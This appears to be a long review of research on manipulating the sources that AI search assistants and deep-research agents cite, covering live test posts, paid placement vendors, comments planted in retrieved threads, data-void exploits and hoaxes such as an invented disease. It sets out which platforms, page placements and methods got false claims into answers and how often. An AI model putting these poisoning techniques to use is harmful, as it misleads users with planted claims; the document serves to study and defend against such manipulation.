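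The cited pages change within weeks, which gives manipulators another opening because a new page doesn't have to replace one that is always cited. The page still has to be somewhere the assistant's search looks, and *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that citations concentrate on a small set of domains. Some of the popular websites let anyone post, including Reddit, which received 13% of Gemini's citations about home internet. A manipulator can also match a title to a likely question as easily as an honest publisher can, and none of the fourteen page features that Chen and Koudas measured shows whether the page is true.

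None of this proves that manipulation works. The 39.7 figure may partly reflect the reverse order, where the model finds a vendor's name, runs another search for it and then cites a page that mentions it. Good vendors may also attract both honest articles and recommendations. Suppose the seed company pays for a place in an article on the best lawn mixes in March, and assistants recommend it more often in April. The payment may not have caused the increase, because people ask about lawns in April and the company probably chose that article because assistants were already citing it. Comparing pages of the same website would not remove either problem.

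The record also doesn't show which pages were manipulated. A cited fake review looks like any other cited review, and a researcher who can't tell them apart can't count the successful manipulations. Failures are even harder to count because planted pages that are never cited don't appear in the record. Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many pages were planted, and usually only the person who published them knows that.

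## Live tests with posts on websites that assistants already cite

Researchers can run a live publication experiment to measure how often manipulation succeeds. They post test pages on the public web, ask deployed assistants about the same subjects, and count the answers that draw on those pages. This tests every step from post to answer, including the assistant's own search.

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such experiments on ten assistants in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026). Four are American (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six are Chinese (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi). The researchers posted through ordinary accounts, and their articles contained no commands to the model.

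### Finding a place to post

An assistant is probably more likely to cite a new page if it already cites the website hosting it, so the researchers first identified those websites. In March 2026 they asked each assistant the same 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

The share of citations that went to the 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin. A fifth of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, went to Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao. For ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, 25.9% of citations went to ByteDance's own websites, 13.5 times the share from the other assistants. The American assistants seem to spread their citations more widely than Wenxin. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the top 25 domains received 28% to 32% of the citations on ChatGPT,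 Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% on Microsoft's Copilot.

Assistants also differ in which websites they cite most. The average overlap (Jaccard) between two assistants' top 20 domains was 0.20, equivalent to sharing six or seven domains. A website that works well for reaching Doubao may therefore be useless for reaching ChatGPT.

Manipulators can only exploit a website that assistants favour if they can post there. In April, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 15 platforms, they rated both the barrier to opening an account and the barrier to posting as low or medium. On 18, review took minutes at most or caused no visible delay.

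The researchers drew their candidates only from cited websites that appeared to accept public posts, so 15 out of 22 is not the share of all cited websites that are open to strangers. The figure also gives every platform the same weight. Reddit, which had 572 citations in the March survey, was one of the more difficult platforms to post on, because new accounts must earn reputation points before they can post freely and moderators are strict about deleting posts. The researchers ran into no limit on publishing videos from new accounts on YouTube, which had 497 citations.

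Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, estimated the same barrier from the type of publisher, without trying to post. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) uses a similar scale of low, medium and high barriers, with a separate class for primary sources. This method can grade thousands of citations, but it misses obstacles such as Reddit's reputation points. On political questions in Japan and the United States, Mochizuki and colleagues found that assistants often cited sources with low barriers but reflected the content of those sources poorly. A test that only counted links would therefore exaggerate their influence.

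### Invented names and numbers

Liu and colleagues used two measures to keep links and content apart:

citation rate = answers that cite at least one test post ÷ all answers collected

marker appearance rate = answers whose text contains at least one marker ÷ all answers collected

A marker is an invented name, phrase or number that the researchers put in a post so they can recognise it in an answer. For example, their articles on an imaginary piece of space engineering credited a nonexistent institute with a 94.7% improvement.

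This works only if the marker was nowhere on the web beforehand. The researchers therefore questioned all ten assistants before publishing anything and calculated what they call prior knowledge density:

prior knowledge density = assistants that gave a substantive answer ÷ assistants asked

An answer is substantive if it makes at least one factual claim specific to the subject. The share of assistants giving a substantive answer had to be below 0.05. There were ten assistants, so even one such answer would bring the share to 0.1 and fail the check. A subject that people already discuss would always fail, so for those subjects the researchers looked for the markers instead. They also searched the web for the markers.

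Such a check gives much better evidence of cause than records of ordinary answers. If nobody had written about the institute or its 94.7% figure before the post, and an assistant repeats both a few days after it goes up, they almost certainly came from the post.

However, a marker doesn't show that the assistant endorsed the claim. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a paid campaign that called a bicycle brand the "king" of its market. Wenxin and Gemini repeated the claim, while Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion. A simple search for the campaign's wording could count all three as successes. Liu and colleagues had no readers in their experiments, so the markers also don't show whether anyone believed the answers. And a post can influence an answer without leaving a marker if the model repeats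 the general message but omits the odd name and the number.

A technical worry is that the markers for the engineering concept include the concept's own name, which a question about it would presumably contain too. Answers that merely repeated the name evidently didn't count, because Yuanbao cited a test post in all five answers and still had a marker rate of zero.

### How often the posts got through

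The main experiment used three subjects: the engineering concept, an invented computer keyboard, and the existing debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers avoided health, finance and politics to avoid harming anyone, so the results don't cover the subjects where manipulation would matter most. They published one article per subject on each of nine websites, 27 articles in all. To choose the websites, they took the domain each assistant cited most among those where they could post. Then they asked each assistant five questions per subject every day for a week.

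Of the 1,004 answers, 176 cited a test post, a citation rate of 17.5%. Only 75 answers, or 7.5%, contained a marker.

The study also reports much higher rates, which leave out all the answers an assistant gave on a subject before the day it first cited a test post:

| Subject | Assistants that cited a post | Citation rate from first citation on | Marker rate from first citation on | Citation rate among all answers (estimate) |
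|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% (129 of 205) | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% (31 of 85) | 4.7% | 9% |
| Existing opinion topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 3.5% | 5% |

The estimates in the last column assume that each subject accounted for a third of the 1,004 answers. Both citation rates use the same number of citing answers, but the conditional rate divides it by far fewer answers because it excludes every assistant that never cited a post, as well as the days before each remaining assistant first cited one. For the keyboard, this excludes seven of the ten assistants.

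Starting the count on a day of success also pushes the rate up. Suppose an assistant gives five answers a day for a week and cites a test post only once, on the last day. Its citation rate is 1 ÷ 35, or 3%, but its rate from the first citation on is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Yuanbao's 100% for the concept comes from a single day with five answers. The conditional rates help show how an assistant treats a post once its search can find it, but Liu and colleagues say they are not comparable with the overall rates. For a publisher, the last column is the better measure of the chance of success.

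The low figure for the opinion topic suggests that it is harder to get new posts cited when plenty of material already exists. The keyboard complicates this, because it was invented too, like the engineering concept. But an assistant can answer a shopper's question well by recommending real keyboards, whereas only the test posts could answer a question about the concept. The result may depend on whether the assistant can answer the question without the post. The experiment can't settle this because it tested only one subject of each type, and any of the three could have been unusual.

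The researchers then tried ten more invented subjects, including a toy, a snack shop and a television programme. Each got three posts, one on each of the websites that had worked best before. Nine of the ten subjects produced at least one citation or marker within a week. A single citation or marker in 210 answers would have been enough to count, but the least successful of the nine had a citation rate of 22.4%. Over all 2,100 answers, the citation rate was 32.4% and the marker rate 28.8%. These rates include every assistant and every day, so they should be compared with the earlier 17.5%, not the 62.9%.

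The test failed completely for the tenth subject, a scented storage box, apparently because the assistants mistook its name for something else. The study also lists the same two numbers as markers for a theme park and a photography project, so those numbers alone weren't enough to tell which post an answer had drawn on.

DeepSeek didn't cite a test post in either experiment, in roughly 300 answers. This may be because it spreads its citations widely, so a post on any one website it often cites would be less likely to reach it. The researchers tried only a handful of websites, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek is safe.

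The replication makes it hard to dismiss the main result as a fluke of one odd subject. A test by the SEO firm Ahrefs also supports it. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) reports that almost every assistant used false stories about an invented paperweight maker. But all of these successes were on subjects about which the web had no other information. For subjects that people already write about, the only figure from Liu and colleagues' main experiment is about 5%, for the opinion topic.

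### A favoured website or more posts

To see how much the choice of website matters, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair matched in length, structure and timing, but took opposite views of the place and carried different markers. The researchers posted one on a website that assistants often cited in the March survey and the other on a website that assistants rarely or never cited.

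In all five pairs, the article on the favoured website was the first to appear in an answer. If both articles had an equal chance of appearing first, this would happen once in 32 times. The researchers then kept adding posts on the less favoured websites. The most successful of these needed 20 posts before any assistant cited one. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts drew no citations in a week.

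The comparison supports the idea that a publisher gains more from posting in a good location than from posting repeatedly. It doesn't show that one well-placed post is worth 20 others, because the destination, the website and the time available for indexing all varied together. The WordPress result is also ambiguous, because a new site with no history may take more than a week to enter a search index, in which case the assistants couldn't have found it.

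Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, also tested websites that the manipulator owns. They put 450 small blogs under one domain, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They made 50 blogs for each of nine designs: seven new techniques, an ordinary page and an old-fashioned spam page. But they told the assistants to look for recommendations only within that domain, partly to avoid polluting real searches. The blogs therefore competed with each other rather than with the rest of the web, so the experiment skipped the step at which the WordPress site seems to have failed.

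Chen and colleagues say that two techniques doubled the manipulation rate, but their figures are each design's share of all the successes, not its success rate. If design made no difference, each of the nine designs would have about 11% of the successes. Pages with their text in short segments had 37.5% of the successes in Perplexity's final answers. All of Perplexity's shares are multiples of 12.5%, so they could be based on as few as eight successes. The models from OpenAI and Google refused to open the test sites.

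The same study reports that assistants blocked 99.78% of ordinary search spam. The researchers collected 1,000 spam pages that ranked in Google's top 50 for some query, put those queries to nine AI search systems, and checked whether the page appeared among the sources. In most of the cases counted as blocked, the system's search hadn't returned the page. ChatGPT's search rarely returns the pages that rank high in Google, so it could easily miss a page tuned for Google even if it had no defence against spam. ChatGPT also ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, and in more than two thirds of those cases it had mistaken the keywords for a statement. The result shows that existing search spam rarely works on assistants, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle spam designed for them.

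Liu and colleagues tested whether more posts help once a publisher has found a good website. They invented six technical products and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing platform.

| Posts about the product | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |
| Citations per post | 24 | 31 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

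Twenty times as many posts came with about five times as many citations, which the researchers describe as an association. Each column represents a different product, and the researchers published the posts at different times. Some of the increase could therefore come from a product name that was easier to search for, or from posts that had more time to enter the index.

The number of affected answers must also have grown much less than the number of citations. If each assistant answered each of the five questions once, there were 50 answers per product, 10 of them from ChatGPT and Qwen, which never cited any of the posts. An answer can cite a single post only once, so 24 answers cited the publisher when there was one post. With 20 posts, at most 40 did. Most of the extra citations were therefore additional links in answers that already cited the publisher. These may still help a manipulator,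 because an answer looks better supported with three sources than with one.

### Quick to appear and slow to disappear

The researchers followed the original 27 articles for 15 days. Doubao cited the engineering concept the day after publication, while citations from ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over days three to five. A single check on the second day would have missed those later citations.

After the eleventh day, the researchers deleted all the articles and kept questioning the assistants. Citations fell, and those for the opinion topic had ended by the twelfth day. But Doubao cited the deleted articles about the concept on each of the remaining four days, and Yuanbao, which hadn't cited the keyboard articles in the first week, did so after they were deleted. Deleted articles were probably still cited because the assistants' search systems keep stored copies or update their indexes late.

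Assistants may keep repeating a fraudulent post after a platform removes it. How long they do so is unknown, because the observation period lasted only four days.

### A citation for 14 dollars

Companies already sell this kind of publishing. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers that advertised better visibility in AI answers. Prices among the English-language providers ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Six of the 13 offered to place posts on several websites according to the study's table, but only three did according to its text.

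At 18:16, the researchers paid one Chinese vendor $14 for its cheapest package to promote an imaginary scientific imaging technique. By 18:44, the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites, four of which were among the sites the assistants cited most. The posts came from existing accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated several markers.

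This shows that the whole process, from payment to citation, can work in an hour and a half. One purchase can't establish a success rate, and this one was on a subject without any competition. A company that sells real lawn seed would have to compete with everything else on the web about lawns.

Tang and colleagues also bought test articles for a fictitious company. Starting from the accounts that published the two articles, they searched for the brands those accounts promoted and found other accounts promoting the same brands, often on the same day or under the same titles. They found 3,755 accounts this way on three Chinese platforms. On one of these, Bilibili, the typical account had nine followers, so human readers were probably not the main audience.

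The researchers then asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine categories in which the network's clients sell. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, the network's accounts had written 4.5%, ranging from zero for ChatGPT to 18% for Wenxin. The overall share rises to 7.2% with probable copies on other websites, and to 20% with every page that named the client, though the 20% also includes honest coverage. The researchers picked categories where they knew the network was active, so these figures don't show how much paid content appears in AI answers generally.

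Where posts appeared again seemed to matter more than how many there were. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had posted for these clients, but only 4 of the 391 Bilibili accounts. In a separate set of 14 clients, the number of posts about a client had no clear relation to how often assistants named it. Tang and colleagues didn't control who published what, so they can't say whether the posts caused any recommendation. Some of the clients are real brands that assistants might have named anyway.

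### A comment in a thread that already ranks

A manipulator can also add a comment to a page that already ranks well, instead of publishing a new page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this for deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources. The researchers considered it unethical to post on the live web, so they instead wrote a program that intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. The program added a short text to a chosen page, such as a Reddit thread, only when the search returned that page.

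The researchers used three open-source agents and 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as antivirus software, brunch and cancelling a cable contract. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions, so a manipulator doesn't need to guess the exact question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

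In the main test, the added text was about 13 words long and recommended an invented product or business:

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, when search returned the page | Report named the invention, all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The figures in the middle column, 38% to 51%, count mentions and leave out the runs where the search didn't return the page, but the study's summary gives them as the share of reports that cited the text. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of the reports named the invention.

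Plenty has been written on these subjects, unlike those of most of the live posts, so the 13 words had to compete with real restaurants and antivirus programs. They often succeeded. However, the researchers assumed much of what a live test would have to show. They chose each page after seeing which pages that agent retrieved. They also assumed that the comment would survive moderation and that the search engine would include it in the short extract it shows for the page, although a new comment in a long thread might never appear there. When they instead added a longer text to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering up to three threads per group, the invention appeared in the reports in 18% to 31% of all runs. The text therefore did not have to appear in the extract, but whether it would survive moderation remains untested, and Reddit was one of the platforms where Liu and colleagues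 found it hardest to post.

Liu and colleagues published real posts, but mostly about things nobody else had written about, while Zhang and colleagues chose realistic subjects but didn't publish posts about them. Neither experiment therefore follows a new post on a well-covered commercial subject from publication to recommendation.

The commercial agents may also differ a good deal from the open-source ones. For the same 176 questions, user-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. The OpenAI product therefore seems unlikely to cite a Reddit comment, though the comment could still affect a report without being cited.

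After an early version of the study came out, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said people were already trying to plant such comments there, and the moderators changed the community's rules. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through one of the open-source agents, with an invented compound in the search results. The agent's search returned the altered text for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named a substance that doesn't exist.

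## Live tests on subjects about which little has been written

Most of the test posts that reached assistants' answers covered subjects nobody else had written about. A manipulator can easily invent such a subject.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject or search phrase on which little or no reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from services that generate a page for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote about the town and did a little search engine optimisation could have reached the first page.

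Search engines made this easier because their designers wanted every query to return something. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd recalls that users at the time were never told there was too little information.

Assistants have the same weakness and make it harder to see. A page of search results from blogs and obscure forums may make a reader cautious, but an assistant turns the same material into a confident paragraph. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews gave a notorious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, practically nobody had asked this before, and one of the few pages on the subject was a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished. The AI Overview linked to that page.

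Google used to put a warning above ordinary search results that it considered unreliable, but it rarely did so. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media (*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*). The warning appeared for about 0.02% of them in October 2023 and for none in September 2024, although the average quality of the results had hardly changed. The researchers also trained a model to recognise low-quality data voids, and it found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had labelled.

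The fuller 2019 version of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* describes five ways to exploit these gaps. The harmless examples below come from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at New York University Abu Dhabi that tested all five on working assistants.

1. Breaking news. People search for an event before reliable reports exist, and the manipulator publishes first. One test page claimed to explain why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red.
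2. New terms. The manipulator coins a phrase, writes about it and then gets people to look it up. "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" were supposedly places where sensors and tracking are switched off.
3. Outdated terms. Writers abandon an old term before searchers do, so a new page can change its meaning. "Heart balm actions", historically lawsuits over emotional harm, became emotional-security claims for pregnant women.
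4. Fragmented concepts. A different name for a familiar idea leads searchers to different pages. Two-factor authentication became "dual-proof login".
5. Loaded questions, which Golebiewski and boyd call problematic queries. The question assumes something so odd that reliable sources have never addressed it, such as that ride-hailing apps set fares according to passengers' social media activity.

Some of these gaps last much longer than others. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared search interest with news coverage for several known data voids. When a news event caused a spike in searches, established media soon supplied reliable material, but search results for less popular phrases could go uncorrected for years.

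All five methods depend on people searching for the right words. To prompt such searches, a manipulator might praise an invented supplement in a parents' forum and urge others to look it up. Guerra and colleagues didn't test this step. They assumed that the user had already heard the claim and would use its key terms, so their results don't apply to a parent who just asks which supplements are safe for children.

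### Fifty-six subjects with one page each

Two of the researchers drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. The others rejected any that might cause harm or that people had already written about, which left 56, or 10 to 12 for each of the five methods. The researchers had ChatGPT write one page of 700 to 1,000 words about each remaining claim, including several markers, such as the nonexistent professor and safety study cited on the page about red aircraft.

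They then put the pages on three kinds of website:

- 20 went on an established domain, more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically;
- 21 went on new sites, and the researchers submitted these pages to Google for indexing;
- 15 went on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to find.

The researchers questioned ChatGPT-5.2 through its website, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through developer interfaces. All three companies have since released newer models. Each assistant got neutral, excited and sceptical versions of 56 questions, which produced 504 answers (56 × 3 × 3). An exploit counted as successful if the answer cited, used or listed the page.

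As a check before publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the subjects. It denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to something real in the other six. Three of those six answers also contained unsupported claims, so an assistant can get such a subject wrong even without manipulation.

After publication, the page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited it, five used it and seven listed it. For 33 of the 41 pages on the established domain or the submitted sites, at least one of the nine answers was a success.

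### The effect of the website

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Established domain | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pages on unsubmitted sites probably failed because they weren't in a search index, not because the assistants rated them unreliable. The answers date from 25 days after publication, so some of these pages might have appeared later. The WordPress posts in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* may have failed for the same reason.

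Guerra and colleagues used a logistic regression to separate the influence of the website from that of the other conditions. Its form is

log odds that the page appears = baseline + method + website + page features + assistant + tone + area + the subject's own level

The regression estimates how much each condition raises or lowers the odds when the others stay the same. The last term accounts for some subjects being easier to exploit than others. Each odds ratio compares one condition with the average for its group. For websites, the ratios were 17.5 for the established domain, 3.4 for the submitted new sites and 0.02 for the unsubmitted ones.

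The figure of 17.5 compares the established domain with an average that includes the unsubmitted sites, which failed completely and made the average very low. The established domain's odds were about five times those of the submitted new sites (17.5 ÷ 3.4). That is still a large advantage, but the experiment can't show that the domain's age caused it, because the sites also differed in hosting, reputation and links.

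Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the assistants and concluded that users couldn't reliably protect themselves by switching. That seems right on average, since the success rates were 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others, but the results differed greatly by type of website. Pages on the established domain appeared in Gemini's answers twice as often as in ChatGPT's, while pages on the submitted new sites appeared in ChatGPT's answers three times as often as in Gemini's. The regression couldn't detect this because it modeled the type of website as having the same effect for every assistant. A test that used only one type would have ranked Gemini as either the most or the least vulnerable of the three, depending on which type it used.

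### News events and loaded questions

The choice of method also mattered. The page appeared in 49% of answers when the false claim was attached to a news event (odds ratio 3.57) and in 19% of answers to loaded questions (odds ratio 0.29). The other three methods didn't differ significantly from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that assistants favour recent pages about a known event and may be more cautious with conspiratorial questions, but they didn't test either explanation.

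The result for news doesn't show that a manipulator can beat reporters to a story. Most of the events were exhibitions, conferences and funding announcements, chosen because they were harmless, and journalists were unlikely to investigate details such as why small aircraft were red. The answers also came weeks after publication, when established media would normally have covered a real breaking story. The only page that attached its claim to a heavily covered criminal case appeared in one of nine answers. The experiment tested minor false claims about well-known events, and such claims may remain uncorrected for much longer than a rumour about a disaster.

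Differences between subjects that the study couldn't explain also accounted for 37% of the variation left after the regression had allowed for everything else. For example, a claim that green jackets at an AI summit were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers, but a claim on the same kind of established site that infrared transfer between phones was coming back appeared in none.

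### Page features that seemed to help

Guerra and colleagues also tested whether optimising the page mattered. They gave 46 of the pages five features: accurate technical terms, statistics, references, an early summary and safety guidance. The other ten pages had none. The pages with the features did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which shows how large an effect the data can rule out. It ruled out a twofold effect, so these features are unlikely to be a major means of manipulation in a data void. That limit is less firm than it sounds, because it rests on only ten pages without the features and subjects varied widely. It is also relative to the midpoint between the two groups, so the groups could differ from each other by more than twofold. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge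 that their estimates may depend on how they calculated the uncertainty, and the approximation they used tends to understate it.

The lack of an effect is surprising because the researchers had picked these five features for their apparent success in an earlier analysis. For that analysis, they asked ChatGPT 282 questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of obscure factual questions for which people have identified useful pages. They used the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser to see which pages its search returned and which it cited. ChatGPT also labelled the pages for 15 features. One regression compared 894 useful pages that the search returned with 4,153 that it missed, and another compared 229 cited pages with 9,358 that the search returned but ChatGPT didn't cite.

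The table gives odds ratios for nine of the features, comparing pages with each feature to pages without it. Ratios in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Feature | Retrieved | Cited once retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| References in the text | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | (1.20) |
| Early summary | (1.00) | 1.32 |
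| Authoritative tone | (0.91) | 0.75 |
| Plain language | (0.94) | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | (0.73) |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favors concrete evidence over polish. Their regression can't establish this, because it compares pages from different websites without controlling for the website or for how well each page matches the question. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, only a page's match to the questions was still associated with citation. They didn't measure statistics or technical terms, so their results don't contradict Guerra and colleagues' findings on those features, but either feature could simply be a sign of a good match. For example, one BrowseComp-style question asks for a football game with a particular number of yellow cards and substitutions. A page that can answer it will contain statistics,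 but adding statistics to some other page won't make that page answer the question.

The result for fluent prose suggests the same thing. Making a page more fluent increased its visibility in both Aggarwal's and Wu's experiments, but fluent pages did worse here. A likely reason is that the answers to obscure factual questions are often in tables and records, which contain little prose. If so, the labels reflect the type of page rather than the effect of writing it well.

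Statistics might help a page in a normal search but not in a data void. They would help by moving the page ahead of its rivals, but a page about "algorithmic sanctuary zones" has no rivals, so optimisation can improve little once the search has found it. The results of the regression and the experiment could therefore both be correct for their own settings.

### Warnings and sceptical questions

Of the 149 answers that cited or used a false test page, 40 (26.8%) carried some kind of warning, counting even mild reservations such as a remark that the source wasn't official. The other 109 repeated or cited the page without expressing any doubt, although it was the only source for its claim.

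Tone had little effect on whether the page appeared, but it did affect the warnings:

| Tone of the question | Page appeared | Warning, if cited or used | Cited or used without a warning, all answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

The differences in the first column could be due to chance. In the regression for warnings, the odds ratios relative to the average were 2.59 for sceptical questions and 0.42 for neutral ones, both statistically significant. When answers to sceptical questions cited or used a page, ChatGPT gave a warning in 7 of 13 and Gemini in 5 of 17.

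The last column shows that the share of answers that passed on the false page without a warning fell from a quarter to about 15% when the question was sceptical. This suggests that scepticism is worthwhile, although Guerra and colleagues describe it as a weak protection and a user who expresses doubt will still often see the page.

A page may also appear in more answers when users repeat the manipulator's phrases in their questions. When the researchers added two phrases from the test page to the neutral question, the page appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. Asking the assistant to look for newer discussions raised the figure from 31% to 34%. The researchers report no significance test for either increase.

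### How far the 31% applies

The researchers questioned the assistants daily, and the figure comes from the first day on which more than 80% of each assistant's results matched those of the previous run. Choosing a stable day makes comparisons between conditions more reliable, but it leaves out the early period when a search engine is still discovering a page. Even over the last five days, only 66% to 77% of subjects, depending on the assistant, kept the same result.

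The 31% also depends on the mix of websites the researchers chose. They assigned fewer pages to the unsubmitted sites because they expected those pages to fail. Without these 15 pages the rate is 42%, and with more of them it would have been below 31%. The rates for each kind of website are therefore more useful than the overall rate.

Guerra and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they published only one page per subject, while a real campaign could publish many pages that seem to confirm each other. Extra pages might well make an answer more convincing and a warning less likely. They may do less to increase the number of affected answers, since most of the additional citations in the tests on Sohu appeared in answers that already cited the publisher.

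The figure is probably too high for most commercial subjects, though, because these pages had almost no competition. The experiment included no well-covered subjects for comparison. Guerra and colleagues explain that success varied so much between subjects that a fair comparison would have to vary how much others had written about the same subject. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose posts drew far more citations on the one concept they invented than on the one existing debate they covered.

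Suppose the seed company invents a name for its seed coating and makes false claims about it on its old, well-indexed website. An assistant asked about the coating by name might repeat the claims more than half the time. But if only 20 of every 2,000 people who ask about lawn seed use that name, the claims reach perhaps a dozen of them.

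## Reported cases of hoaxes, fraud, marketing and propaganda

The researchers who published test pages on the live web kept to harmless subjects, most of which they had invented. For medical symptoms, bank logins and wars, the evidence is mainly reported cases. In some, a journalist or researcher planted the false page. In others, a security firm or think tank found the falsehood while questioning assistants. Few of the reports compare the assistants' answers with anything else, such as an ordinary search engine's results for the same questions.

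### Hoaxes by journalists and researchers

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on a little-visited personal website ranking technology journalists by their hot dog eating. It ranked him first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The BBC reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the ranking within a day, but Claude did not. Some answers suggested that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, the assistants seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

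Nobody else had ranked journalists in this way, so the cause is hardly in doubt, but the page also had no competition.

In Makosiewicz's test for Ahrefs, false stories about a paperweight maker competed with an official list of questions and answers on the maker's own website. Makosiewicz reports that ChatGPT cited the official answers most of the time, while Copilot mixed details from all the sources into one confident story. Claude never used the website and kept replying that the brand didn't exist. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Perplexity and Grok repeated false founders, cities and production figures. One of the most effective planted pages was a Medium article presented as an investigation. It corrected some of the earlier lies, which made its new ones more believable.

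ChatGPT passed the Ahrefs test and failed Germain's, as would a model that simply accepts a website's claims about its owner. This is only a possible explanation, since the two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT. Still, an assistant shouldn't get credit for resisting manipulation when it has only followed the official source, because in a real dispute the company's own page may be the false one. Passing the Ahrefs test therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT was the hardest to fool.

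In April 2026, *Nature*'s news section reported that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The supposed symptoms included sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. The preprints contained obvious jokes, such as thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy. Even so, several popular assistants described the condition as real in 2025, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

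The published accounts don't establish how the disease got into the answers. The preprints had been online since 2024, so an assistant could have found them in a search or learned of them in training. Testing the same models with search turned off would have helped distinguish these possibilities. A model might also have made up symptoms from the name alone, much as ChatGPT made unsupported claims about a few of the subjects that Guerra and colleagues invented. An answer can be traced to the preprints only if it includes details that first appeared in them.

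The fake disease also reached the medical literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the paper. It is unknown whether an assistant supplied the reference. The same article quotes a researcher's remark in *Nature* that models make more mistakes when a text reads as if a doctor wrote it. Similarly, Bagga and colleagues found that sober, factual-sounding prose triggered fewer warnings from a model than hype did.

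### Fifty thousand invented statistics

Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at the GEO firm Peec AI, carried out a much larger hoax. In a single day in March 2026, Yesilyurt had GPT-4.1 write about 50,000 pages of statistics for a new website, on subjects such as online shopping and social media in 200 countries. Nobody checked the numbers. According to KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026), a German report on the test, the project cost about $50 and later grew by 15,000 list articles.

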